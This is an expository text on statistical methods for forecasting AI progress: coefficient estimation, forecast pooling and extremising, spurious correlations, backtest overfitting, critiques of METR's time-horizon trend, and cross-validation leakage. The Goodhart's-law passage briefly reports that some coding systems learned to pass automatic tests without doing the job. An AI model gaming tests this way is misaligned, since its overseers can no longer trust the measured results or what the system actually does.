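Sometimes the observations cannot determine the coefficients. Suppose a developer always doubles a model's size and its training data together, and each joint doubling reduces the model's error by 10%. The improvement may come entirely from size, entirely from data, or from any mixture of the two. Equations that divide the improvement differently fit the existing observations equally well, and they predict held-out joint doublings equally well. For a model with twice the size and the same data, however, their predictions range from no reduction in error to a 10% reduction. An analyst can detect the problem by comparing what several equally good sets of coefficients predict for the case of interest. Solving it requires observations in which size and data change separately.

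Contamination, or training on test questions, differs from overfitting to noise because the model has memorised correct answers. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 AI models for probabilities on questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction market. Many of the questions had resolved before some models' training data ended, so those models might have read the outcomes. The frontier models appeared 35.8% better than small models that run on a local computer. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, the gap was 8.9%. Contamination is the obvious explanation for the drop, though perhaps not for all of it. A later cutoff also gives a model legitimate background on events shortly before a question resolves, and with only 94 questions, the gap could differ considerably by chance.

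Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. Suppose the share of automatic tests a coding system passes predicts well how useful programmers find it, including for held-out systems. A developer then trains new systems to raise that share, and they learn to pass the tests without doing the job, as some systems have done on METR's tasks. Held-out data from before the change could not have revealed the problem, because the fitted relationship was real at the time. Programmers' ratings of systems built before and after the change would reveal it.

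### When estimating beats fixing

An analyst can often fix a coefficient in advance at zero, one or a value from theory. Ord's constant hazard, for instance, fixes the Weibull shape at 1. A fixed value is usually somewhat wrong, but it contains no noise from the data.

With one standardised input x, suppose the outcome is βx plus noise with variance s². The least-squares estimate of β is right on average and has variance s²/n. Since x² averages 1, using the estimate gives an expected squared error on fresh outcomes of s² + s²/n. Using a fixed value c gives s² + (β − c)². Estimation therefore pays only if s²/n is smaller than (β − c)², or

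n > s² / (β − c)²

If s² is 1 and the fixed value is off by 0.2, the coefficient is worth estimating when there are more than 25 observations. The threshold rises to 100 observations if the value is off by 0.1, and to 400 if it is off by 0.05. With several uncorrelated inputs, the same rule applies with the sum of the squared gaps in place of (β − c)² and the number of observations per coefficient, n/p, in place of n.

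The rule explains the size of AIC's penalty. An analyst who follows AIC estimates the coefficient when the squared distance between the estimate and c exceeds 2s²/n, which is the average squared distance at the break-even point. Conventional significance tests are much stricter. With a gap of 0.2, an analyst needs about 96 observations for an even chance of a significant result at the 5% level. A coefficient can therefore be worth estimating with far fewer observations than it takes to show that the fixed value is wrong.

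In practice the analyst does not know the gap between the true coefficient β and the fixed value c, but a compromise between estimating the coefficient and fixing it can do better than either. With 25 observations and a gap of 0.2, estimating and fixing each add 0.04 to the error, while the midpoint between the estimate and the fixed value adds only 0.02. Regularisation makes this kind of compromise by pulling the estimate toward the fixed value. The best strength for the pull is λ = s²/(β − c)², which is 25 here, but a roughly correct strength captures most of the benefit. Giving all AI systems one slope, as METR's best-predicting curve does, is a cruder compromise of the same kind.

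### Equal weights

Psychologists met this trade-off when they tried to predict people's performance from test scores and grades. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes compared fitted weights with unoptimised ones. Dawes and a colleague first standardised the inputs and gave each the sign that common sense suggested. They then tried equal weights, and 10,000 sets of random weights for each prediction problem. The table shows how strongly each kind of prediction correlated with the outcome in three of the problems.

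| Outcome | Observations per input | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted, in-sample | Fitted, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 78 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 90 students | 9 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings, 111 students | 37 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

The last two columns show overfitting. With 90 students and 10 inputs, the correlation dropped from 0.69 in-sample to 0.57 on held-out data, slightly below the result for equal weights. With 861 patients and 11 inputs, there was no drop, and the fitted weights did much better than equal weights. For the faculty ratings, the held-out test used weights fitted to half the students, so there were only about 18 observations per input.

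Dawes concluded from other researchers' simulations that fitted weights need 15 to 20 observations per input before they predict better than equal ones. By the break-even rule, this threshold corresponds to a sum of squared gaps, over all the weights, of between s²/20 and s²/15. With 10 inputs, a typical fixed weight would then be off by about 0.08 of the noise's standard deviation. The match is rough because a correlation ignores the overall scale of the predictions, but it suggests why the threshold should be lower when equal weights are badly wrong and higher when they are nearly right.

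Equal weights do so well partly because predictions are not very sensitive to the exact weights. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. Equal weighting also relied on expert knowledge, since experts had chosen the inputs and knew whether each was positively or negatively related to the outcome. In Dawes's most extreme example, a single ratio of assets to liabilities correctly classified 48 of 60 firms as solvent or soon to be bankrupt, while loan officers averaged 44.4. But the officers had asked for five ratios, and if someone picked the best of the five after seeing the results, that choice was also a way of fitting the data.

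### Averaging forecasts

People who combine forecasts face the same choice between equal and estimated weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that the simple average often outperforms more complicated weighting schemes. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

Suppose two forecasters' errors average zero and correlate at 0.8, and the weaker forecaster's typical error is 10% larger. If the better forecaster's errors have a variance of 1, the simple average has an error variance of 0.993. The best possible weights, 0.73 and 0.27, reduce this to 0.968, a gain of 2.5%. But estimating the weights from n past forecasts adds about 0.968/n to the error variance, so an analyst needs about 40 past forecasts to match the simple average. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits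 Smith and Wallis with essentially this explanation of why a simple average can beat estimated weights: when the best weights are close to equal, the error in estimating them outweighs the gain.

If the weaker forecaster's typical error is 50% larger, the simple average has a variance of 1.41, which is worse than using the better forecaster alone. The best weights are then 1.24 and −0.24, because the two forecasters share so much error that subtracting a little of the weaker forecast cancels some of the shared error. These weights give a variance of 0.95, and estimating them beats simple averaging after only a few forecasts. Equal weights are therefore a good default only when the forecasters are of similar quality. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) lists equal expected performance among its conditions for equal weights to be optimal, and calls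 it a plausible assumption when an analyst is uncertain about the forecasters' relative quality.

Estimation error may not fully explain the puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that the process behind the data can change, so weights that suited past data no longer suit future data. The evidence for the puzzle is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) reports that standard tests of forecast accuracy can rarely distinguish estimated from equal weights, because variation in the underlying forecasts is much larger than the effect of the weights. A study that finds no significant advantage for estimated weights may have lacked the power to detect one.

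### Pushing pooled forecasts away from the middle

An average of good forecasts is often too cautious. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, give an example in which a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. Two experts each see one flip, both see heads, and each correctly estimates the chance of heads at 2/3. The average is 2/3, but someone who had seen both flips would say 3/4. Each expert has allowed for the limits of one flip, and averaging does not undo that caution. Extremising corrects for it by moving the average further from the prior, the estimate that one would make without any of the experts' evidence:

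pooled forecast = prior + d × (average − prior)

In the coin example, d = 1.5 gives the right answer, but the best factor depends on how much the experts' information overlaps. It should be 1 if they all know the same thing, and k if k experts hold independent pieces of information that add up to the answer.

Neyman and Roughgarden derive a single factor for use when the overlap is unknown. They assume that each expert reports the correct expectation given that expert's own evidence, that the person pooling the forecasts knows the prior, and that additional evidence has diminishing returns, in a precise sense they call projective substitutes. They then look for the d that gives the best guaranteed performance in the worst case:

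d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

The factor d is 1.29 for two experts and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. For two experts, using this factor guarantees at least 76% of the improvement over the prior that someone with both experts' evidence could achieve, compared with 71% for plain averaging. The calculation uses no past outcomes, so d is a derived coefficient.

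Others have fitted such a factor to past questions, and one AI system allows a direct comparison. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system that searches the news, makes ten forecasts for each question and pools them. They found that language models' forecasts are too close to 50%, so they multiplied the log odds of the pooled forecast, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a constant. With a constant of √3, a forecast of 60% becomes 67%, and 85% becomes 95%. They tested this correction and more flexible ones on questions from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench. Without correction, the average Brier score was 0.1140.

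| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted to the same benchmark | Fitted to another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the log odds | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | n/a | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

Alur and colleagues scored fits to the same benchmark by leaving out each question in turn, and fitting barely improved on the fixed constant, √3. When they fitted the constant to another set of questions, the gain was little more than half as large as with √3. Isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls, lost nearly all its benefit on new questions. Alur and colleagues kept √3 to avoid overfitting, although 2.27 would have given their system the best score on this benchmark.

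This result supports using a fixed coefficient, but it is weaker support for the derivation. Neyman and Roughgarden move an average away from a known prior, and they set aside other methods designed for probabilities. Multiplying the log odds moves a forecast away from 50%, whatever the prior is. If similar events happen 10% of the time and the pooled forecast is 30%, their formula would raise the forecast, while the log-odds correction lowers it to 19%. The ten forecasts also come from the same system and probably share much of their information, in which case the ideal factor may be close to 1. The √3 factor may mainly be correcting the models' hedging, which the derivation assumes is absent.

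### Combining AI forecasters

AI forecasters differ widely in quality and can answer thousands of questions, so the conditions for fitted weights are often better than they were for Dawes's students. Douven fitted weights to 160 questions with a lightly regularised logistic regression and tested them on the 94 later questions. The fitted combination had a lower Brier score than every individual model and every classical average, even with only about 11 questions per model, fewer than the old rule of thumb requires. The 15 models ranged from small to frontier, which makes equal weights a poor starting point.

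Douven also trained a neural network with two hidden layers to combine the forecasts. By the dimensions given, it has 3,137 coefficients, about 20 for every training question. It performed about as well as the logistic regression, so the extra coefficients brought no clear benefit. Short training and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, kept them from doing much harm. The training questions were the potentially contaminated ones, so the weights reflected some models' exposure to the answers, which probably hurt both methods' performance on the later questions.

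Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. From ForecastBench data they formed 16 groups of AI forecasters, covering 70 forecasters in all, whose members had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. They tested whether pairs of weaker forecasters could match the most accurate one in their group, fitting two weights per pair on about half the questions and scoring the combined forecasts on the rest. With fitted weights, 28.1% of 1,121 pairs matched or beat the best forecaster, compared with 6.2% with a simple average. In groups that shared at least 4,000 questions, the figures were 67% and 12%. Each weight was estimated from hundreds of observations, so estimation added almost no error.

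The weights favoured the better member of each pair, but they could also lower the combined forecast, because Peng and colleagues did not require them to sum to 1. For the best pairs in the larger groups, the weights sum to between 0.66 and 0.79, so if both members forecast 60%, the combined forecast is between 40% and 48%. Much of the advantage over a simple average may therefore come from correcting a general tendency to overestimate the chance of "yes". In a separate control, Peng and colleagues found that recalibrating single forecasters could not generally explain why weak pairs beat strong models.

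They also fitted weights to log odds, and for the best pairs the weights sum to between 0.65 and 0.85. When a pair agrees, a sum below 1 pulls the forecast towards 50%, whereas √3 pushes it away. The fit has no separate term for the lean towards "yes", which may explain part of this. Still, the right correction evidently varies between sets of forecasters, so a constant that helped one system could harm another.

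The main test by Peng and colleagues may make the fitted weights look better than they are. Some ForecastBench questions have several parts, such as whether two events will both happen or only one of them. Peng and colleagues divided these parts at random, so closely related ones could end up in both halves of the data. Their finding that at least one weak pair matched the best forecaster in 11 of 16 groups is even more favorable to the weak pairs, because they chose the best pair using the test scores.

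The gain from combining forecasts also depends on how much the forecasters' errors overlap. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports that the strongest frontier models make highly correlated forecasts. When five forecasts were allowed per question, the best allocation divided them among four models instead of taking all five from the strongest.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on forecasting the fortunes of new ventures, in which simple combinations of models mostly failed to beat the best single model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions correlated with the outcomes at 0.74, better than an equal-weight combination of all 20 AI models or of the top three. Only its combination with GPT-5 Mini did better, at 0.77, and that difference was not statistically significant. This pattern is expected when forecasters differ in skill. But the researchers could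 identify the best model only after the outcomes were known. Choosing it amounts to fitting the combination's weights and putting all the weight on one model, and the winner among 20 probably owes some of its lead to luck. Anyone relying on it in the next tournament should expect a correlation somewhat below 0.74.

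## Spurious signals and the tests that expose them

An analyst who searches many possible relationships for the strongest may find one that appears only by chance, just as an analyst who picks the best of 20 forecasters may pick one who was lucky. Spurious signals also come from shared trends, a few unusual observations and the calculation itself. A test that detects one of these problems often misses the others.

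### Chance and search

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed that a routine way of choosing predictors can make pure noise look significant. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2009) describes the set-up. Freedman took a table of random numbers with 100 rows and 51 columns, and used one column as the outcome and the other 50 as predictors. He fitted a regression with all the predictors, then fitted it again with only those that looked promising. Several of them then seemed clearly related to the outcome, although none was.

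Part of the reason is that the surviving predictors had already passed one test on the same data. Refitting also makes them look stronger. Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated, the noise has variance 1, and the analyst keeps every predictor that is significant at the 25% level. About 12 of the 50 pass, and on average 2.5 are significant at the 5% level in the first fit. These 12 match more of the noise than 12 arbitrary predictors would, so the second fit leaves residuals that are too small and gives a noise variance estimate of about 0.73. The low estimate raises every t-ratio (a coefficient divided by its standard error) by about 17%. On average, 4.5 of the 12 are now significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.6 for 12 fresh noise predictors.

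Random predictors also correlate with one another by chance, which can make the effect larger. In a simulation in *p values sample size and data mining* (2018), 5 of the 100 variables in a regression were significant at the 5% level and 1 at the 1% level, as chance alone would produce. Refitting with the 37 most promising variables raised the counts to 19 and 7. *Honest Confidence Intervals for the Error Variance in Stepwise Regression* gives a more extreme case, in which an automatic search using 48 observations added 16 of 50 columns of random noise to an equation that already contained the return on the S&P 500 share index. Five of the noise columns had larger t-ratios than the index.

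Selecting predictors by significance also makes the confidence intervals around their coefficients unreliable. Lukacs and colleagues generated 40 observations and 20 noise predictors, and used a stepwise procedure that adds and removes predictors according to their significance. The 95% intervals for the selected predictors contained the true value, zero, only 42% of the time. In another simulation, one predictor had a real but weak effect of 0.05. When the procedure selected that predictor, its estimated effect averaged 0.168, because the procedure selected it mainly in datasets that happened to exaggerate the effect.

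The datasets in AI forecasting are often smaller than these. Suppose an analyst has capability scores for 14 AI systems and tries 50 unrelated predictors one at a time. A single worthless predictor has a median R-squared of 0.04, but the best of 50 has a median of about 0.41. Tested as if it were the only predictor, the winner would have a p-value of 0.014. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong when no relationship exists.)

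A permutation test, or shuffle test, corrects for the search. The analyst reassigns the 14 capability scores to the systems at random, repeats the whole search and records the best R-squared. After 999 shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real result) / 1,000

If the best real predictor has an R-squared of 0.45, its ordinary p-value is 0.009. But about 35% of searches through 50 independent noise predictors find one that fits at least as well. To be significant at the 5% level after such a search, the best predictor needs an R-squared of about 0.61, compared with 0.28 for a predictor the analyst named in advance.

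After each shuffle of the scores, the analyst must repeat every step that depended on the outcomes, including choosing transformations and excluding awkward systems. Shuffling the scores against the winning predictor alone would reproduce the p-value of 0.009. A simpler correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives a level of 0.1% and nearly the same threshold, 0.61. *Backtesting* argues that a t-ratio of 2 is no longer adequate evidence once a researcher has tried 100 variables.

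Shuffling has an advantage when predictors are correlated, because it preserves those correlations. *Strategies for assessing skill and significance of screening regression models* (Lanzante, 1984) provides significance charts for climate researchers who screen many predictors, but the charts apply only to independent predictors. AI systems' benchmark scores are usually correlated. Dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests would then be too strict, because 50 similar predictors offer fewer independent opportunities for a chance match than 50 unrelated ones.

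Passing a shuffle test does not rule out a confounder, a third variable that affects both the predictor and the outcome. Suppose richer developers train more capable systems and also list more authors on their technical reports. If capability and the number of authors each correlate with the developer's budget at 0.9 and nothing else connects them, they correlate with each other at 0.81. That is an R-squared of 0.66, enough to pass the shuffle test even after a search through 50 predictors. The association is real and could help predict the capability of a similar developer's next system, but adding authors would not make a system more capable. Response length can also be a confounder when voters prefer longer answers and stronger systems happen to write them.

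Adjusting for the budget would remove the association in this example, but only if the analyst had measured the budget and thought to include it. More shuffles would not help. Freedman (1997) complained that social scientists often have only vague ideas about which variables matter and what causes what, and that they choose functional forms for convenience, but still thought regression could be useful for summarising data and making predictions. An experiment that changes the predictor and holds the rest constant gives much better evidence of cause.

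### Correcting for many attempted models

Repeating a search may be impossible if it took months or if nobody wrote down the steps. Financial analysts often face this problem because they can test millions of trading rules on the same price history, and they have developed corrections that use a record of the attempts. They usually measure a rule's performance in such a test, called a backtest, by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of returns.

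Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct it for selection among many trials and for returns that do not follow a bell curve. Their calculation starts with the best ratio one should expect from N independent strategies without any skill:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹(x) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability x. The term in square brackets is about 1.6 for 10 trials, 2.5 for 100 and 3.9 for 10,000. The hurdle rises quickly at first and then slowly, so a real discovery can still be confirmed after a very large search.

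The second step compares the winner's ratio, SR, with this hurdle:

DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − aSR + (k − 1)SR²/4))

T is the number of periods, a is the skewness of the returns (how lopsided they are), and k is their kurtosis (how often extreme values occur). SR and SR₀ must both be per period. The result is the deflated Sharpe ratio, a probability that analysts usually require to be at least 0.95.

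In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) applied the deflated Sharpe ratio to trading strategies that a language model had devised. The system logged 102 trials on data from 2017 to 2021. The best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 from holding the shares. The test's hurdle was 1.21. With five years of data, the standard error of an annual ratio is about 1/√5, or 0.45, so the strategy was (1.69 − 1.21)/0.45, or 1.07, standard errors above the hurdle. That gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86, which was too low to pass the test. On data from 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, and it returned 4.7% while holding the shares returned 40.8%.

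The number of trials can matter more than the record. Holding the shares gets a deflated ratio of 0.99 if the analyst specified that strategy in advance, but 0.45 if it is treated as the winner of the 102-trial search. A short record also raises the hurdle. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports 545 trials and only 139 test days. Those figures put the hurdle at 0.26 per day, or roughly 4 per year, and no strategy in the study came close to it.

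According to an article from the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* that Donoho (2020) used in a guest lecture, anyone with five years of data who tries more than 45 independent configurations is almost guaranteed to find an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, even if the true value is zero. The formula does give an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1 for 45 configurations, but "almost guaranteed" is too strong because the chance that at least one of them reaches 1 is about 44%.

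Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, proposed a different check, which measures how well the selection procedure works:

1. Build a table with one column for each strategy tried and one row for each period.
2. Cut the rows into 16 blocks and list all 12,870 ways of choosing eight of them.
3. For each choice, find the strategy that did best on those eight blocks, then find its rank among all the strategies on the other eight.

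The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of data splits in which the strategy that performs best in-sample ranks below the median out of sample. If selecting strategies this way were no better than picking at random, the probability would be about 50%.

Bailey and colleagues tried the method on simulated prices, so they knew whether there was a real pattern to find. They first generated 1,000 days of prices as a random walk, in which each day's change is independent of the past, and searched 8,800 rules for trading on particular days of the month. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, which would have been significant at the 1% level in an ordinary test, but the method gave a 55% probability of overfitting. When they generated prices with a real monthly pattern, the best ratio was only slightly higher, at 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

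The two corrections can disagree. For Gencay's 102 trials, the probability of overfitting was only 1%, although the winning strategy later did badly. Most of the candidates lost money, so the winner kept its high rank among them without being good. Conversely, if all the strategies are good and nearly equal, their order is mostly luck and the probability of overfitting is high.

Neither correction detects data that contain the answer. Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7, its deflated ratio was 1.00, and it did even better on the later data. Failing a correction also doesn't prove that a strategy is worthless. In five repeated searches, every winner made money on the later data, but none passed. Even without any search, a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of data for its estimated ratio to be two standard errors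 above zero.

Both methods also depend on a complete record of trials. An analyst who hides failed attempts lowers the hurdle, and one who adds attempts that were bound to fail makes the winner's rank look more stable. Bailey and colleagues complain that published backtests almost never state how many trials preceded them, and published AI trend lines usually omit this too. As Gencay points out, an AI agent running the search makes the problem worse, since it may run dozens of trials before anyone sees a number, but software can log every trial.

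### Shared trends

Two quantities that both change steadily over time will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. Yule (1926) called such results "nonsense-correlations" and gave the example of the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England and the death rate, both of which fell from 1866 to 1911. *Nonsense! Correlations!* (2014) gives their correlation as 0.95. A modern example from an Economics Committee Newsletter is the correlation of 0.94 between the number of honey-producing bee colonies in the United States and the marriage rate in Vermont.

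Any two measures of AI that rise with release date can correlate strongly, even if nothing but the date connects them. In that case, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with the date. One reanalysis found that a straight line in release date accounts for 92% of the variation in METR's time horizons. If the same were true of both measures, each would correlate with the date at 0.96 and with the other at 0.92. With 14 systems, the probability of a correlation this strong arising by chance would be below one in 100,000 under an ordinary significance test.

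Unrelated series can appear related even without steady trends. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974), Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of independent random walks, which have no built-in direction. An ordinary test at the 5% level showed a significant relationship in about three-quarters of the pairs. Each step in a random walk carries into all later values, so neighbouring observations are nearly the same. Fifty of them contain much less information than 50 independent observations, but the test treats them as independent.

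A simple shuffle test also fails here. Shuffling one of the measures destroys its trend, so the analyst compares two trending series with pairs in which only one has a trend. The real correlation will be stronger than the correlation in nearly every shuffle.

The analyst should remove the trend from each measure before correlating them. One way is to fit a straight line to each measure against release date and correlate the residuals. This shows whether systems that are unusually strong for their date on one measure are also unusually strong on the other. Another is differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous one. A constant trend adds the same amount to every change, so it doesn't affect the correlation between changes.

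The right way to remove a trend depends on how the series arose. Subtracting a line works for noise around a steady trend, but a random walk still wanders afterward, and two such series can still produce nonsense correlations. Differencing handles random walks, but it doubles the variance of the noise if the data are a steady trend plus noise. The analyst must also choose the trend's functional form. If progress on both measures sped up in the same year and the analyst subtracts straight lines, the shared bend remains in both sets of residuals.

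Detrending can also remove a real relationship. The computing power used to train AI systems and the systems' capabilities have both risen over time. If computing power had risen perfectly smoothly, subtracting its trend would leave no variation to compare with capability, however much it contributed to capability. Small samples make real relationships even easier to miss. If the detrended measures have a true correlation of 0.5, an analyst needs about 30 systems for an 80% chance of finding it significant, so a null result from 14 systems is weak evidence that two measures are unrelated. A correlation that survives detrending still does not establish cause, because a confounder can affect the deviations from a trend as well as the trend itself.

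### Influential observations

A few observations can create a relationship that the rest do not support. Suppose 13 AI systems show no correlation between two measures, and a fourteenth lies five standard deviations above the others' average on both. The R-squared for all 14 is 0.41, about the same as for the best of 50 worthless predictors, and it falls to zero when the analyst removes the fourteenth system. A shuffle test would give a p-value of about 4%, because one shuffle in 14 pairs the two extreme values again, and about half of those shuffles produce an R-squared at least as high as the original.

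The usual check is to leave out each observation in turn, refit and report the largest change. When many observations are similar, one may hide another's influence, so it makes more sense to leave out whole groups, such as all the tasks from one source or all the systems from one developer. Researchers have done the same with votes on AI leaderboards.

Some of METR's time horizon results are fragile and others are sturdy. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* looked at METR's data from when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best system. Only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours. The system succeeded on nearly 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The post attributes the low estimate to six tasks of two to four hours that the system failed, which pulled the whole logistic curve down.

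That explanation is plausible, but the post infers it from the shape of the curve and does not report a horizon refitted without the six tasks. A logistic curve with a 59-minute horizon and a slope of 1 predicts about 25% success on three-hour tasks. If each task were an independent draw, a system would fail all six about 18% of the time, so the failures are not very surprising. Most of the six tasks were cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on such material for safety reasons. Six results are too few to tell whether the failures were due to that or to bad luck.

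The post also questioned METR's plot of AI systems' average success rate against task length. It suggested that the straight line came from the SWAA tasks, which take people less than about a minute, and that a line through the longer tasks alone would be almost vertical. When a reader refitted the line without the SWAA tasks, the slope barely changed, from −0.072 to −0.076 per doubling of task length, but R-squared fell from 0.83 to 0.51.

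The smaller R-squared is only weak evidence against the trend, because R-squared depends on the range of the input as well as on the scatter around the line. With the same scatter, cutting the spread of task lengths (on a logarithmic scale) by slightly more than half would account for the whole drop. A member of METR replied that the short tasks were included to widen the range, and that adding them would have lowered R-squared if AI systems weren't better at shorter tasks. The refit supports METR's claim about the slope, but it also shows that human time explains only about half of the variation in difficulty among the tasks that matter for current systems.

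In a straight-line forecast, the latest system usually has the most influence. With 14 systems released a month apart, raising the last one's score by one point raises the forecast for seven months later by 0.46 points. For a system in the middle of the series, the effect is 0.1 points or less. Leaving out the newest system shows how much the forecast depends on it, but not whether the forecast would be better without it, because an influential observation may be correct. Analysts who delete points until they like the line are again searching for a result they prefer.

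### Patterns made by the calculation

*How to game the METR plot* also argues that the exponential growth in time horizons follows almost automatically from METR's method. Its author estimated each system's time horizon using only the overall share of tasks it solved, the distribution of task lengths, and a logistic curve with β fixed at 0.7. This gave nearly the same exponential trend as METR's chart, even though it ignored which tasks each system had solved.

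Part of this result has a mathematical explanation. When β is fixed, the maximum-likelihood horizon h is the one at which the curve's expected number of successes equals the actual number. Two systems with the same overall accuracy on the same tasks therefore always get the same horizon, even if one solved the short tasks and the other solved the long ones.

Suppose a suite's tasks run from 1 minute to 16 hours and are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that as many fall between 1 and 2 minutes as between 4 and 8 hours. The table shows the horizon for each level of accuracy under two rules. In the middle column, a system solves every task up to its horizon and none beyond it.

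| Share of tasks solved | Horizon with a sharp cutoff | Horizon with a logistic curve, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31 min | 31 min |
| 60% | 62 min | 71 min |
| 70% | 122 min | 171 min |
| 80% | 243 min | 469 min |

With the sharp cutoff, each gain of 10 percentage points doubles the horizon, so steady gains in accuracy make it grow exponentially even without a logistic curve. With the logistic curve, the horizon grows somewhat faster, especially near the top of the suite. One commenter observed that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 75% of METR's tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Opus 4.5 had roughly twice the horizon.

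A METR researcher, speaking personally, gave essentially this explanation in reply to the post. The researcher replaced the logistic curve with a deliberately crude alternative and still got an exponential trend, although some of the fits were very bad and the error bars became huge. On this account, the trend arises because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate, and AI systems consistently tend to do worse on longer tasks. Another reader estimated the horizons using only nearby tasks, without assuming a curve for the whole range, and found a similar trend with wider intervals. The post's author then accepted that the logistic curve probably did not matter.

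Simulated data can help show whether the method itself creates the trend. The analyst invents systems with known properties, generates their results, runs the full calculation and compares the estimates with the true values. Bailey and colleagues used the same approach when they tested their method on random walks.

In one simulation, the true horizon grows by 30 minutes per generation, from 30 to 60, 90 and 120 minutes. With the sharp cutoff, the systems solve about 50%, 60%, 66% and 70% of the tasks. Converting these shares back gives the same linearly growing horizons, so the calculation doesn't turn every kind of progress into an exponential. The spacing of the tasks doesn't create an exponential either. If the tasks were evenly spaced in minutes, systems with horizons of 31, 62, 122 and 243 minutes would solve about 3%, 6%, 13% and 25% of them. Accuracy would no longer rise steadily,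 but the estimated horizons would be the same.

A different simulation supports the post. In it, task length has no effect: successive systems solve 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the tasks at every length. These systems have no meaningful time horizon, but with β fixed at 0.7, the calculation still returns the horizons in the table's last column, and a chart of them would show rapid exponential growth. METR's usual method, which also fits β, would reveal the problem by giving slopes near zero. METR's variant with a single slope for all systems would reveal it too, but only if the analyst estimates that slope and looks at it.

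The post is therefore right that, once the slope is fixed, a time horizon contains no information about a system beyond its accuracy on a given set of tasks. Its stronger claim, that the exponential trend is almost a tautology, is wrong. The trend depends on steady gains in raw scores, which could have stopped, and on longer tasks being harder for AI systems, which METR's data support.

A method can recover every simulated horizon and still mislead if real systems differ from the simulated ones in ways the analyst didn't think to include. The post's more serious objection is that few of the tasks were in the range that mattered in 2025, their topics were public, and many involved the cybersecurity and machine-learning skills that developers were trying to improve. One of the researchers behind METR's original paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was among the main reasons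 people read too much into the chart. Simulating results on the same kinds of tasks would not show how the systems perform on other work.

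## Validation on data the fit has not used

The choice of held-out data determines whether a low held-out error means that a model will also predict next year's AI systems well. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) points out that "prediction" has no definite meaning for related observations until someone specifies the new observation and the data available for predicting it. Filling in a missing score for an existing system is a different task from forecasting the score of a system that nobody has built, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

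### Choosing what to hold out

In random k-fold cross-validation, the analyst shuffles the observations and divides them into k equal groups, called folds. The analyst fits the model to all but one fold, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has been the test set. The average error estimates how well the model would predict another observation from the same mixture, which is what matters when filling gaps in a table of results.

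Information leaks if the analyst uses the held-out observations in any step before the split. In the earlier example, an analyst searches 50 worthless predictors for the one that best matches 14 systems' capability scores. If the analyst searches using all 14 systems and cross-validates only the winner, the winner will typically seem to explain roughly 30% of the variation in held-out scores, though it explains none. To avoid this, the analyst has to repeat the search for every fold without the held-out systems. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) distinguishes eight types of leakage. It also examines studies that predict civil wars, and reports that nobody could have caught their errors by reading the papers.

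A random split also overstates a model's accuracy when held-out observations are closely related to observations in the training data. A grouped split prevents this by putting related observations in the same fold. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), for example, uses 34 models from 10 developers to predict scores on a science test from scores on a programming test. It holds out one developer at a time to test how well the relationship carries over to a developer not used in the fit. Leakage still occurs if the groups are too narrow. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI models often share a base model or much of their training text, and that developers train some models to imitate others. Holding out one developer may therefore leave a near copy of its system in the training data.

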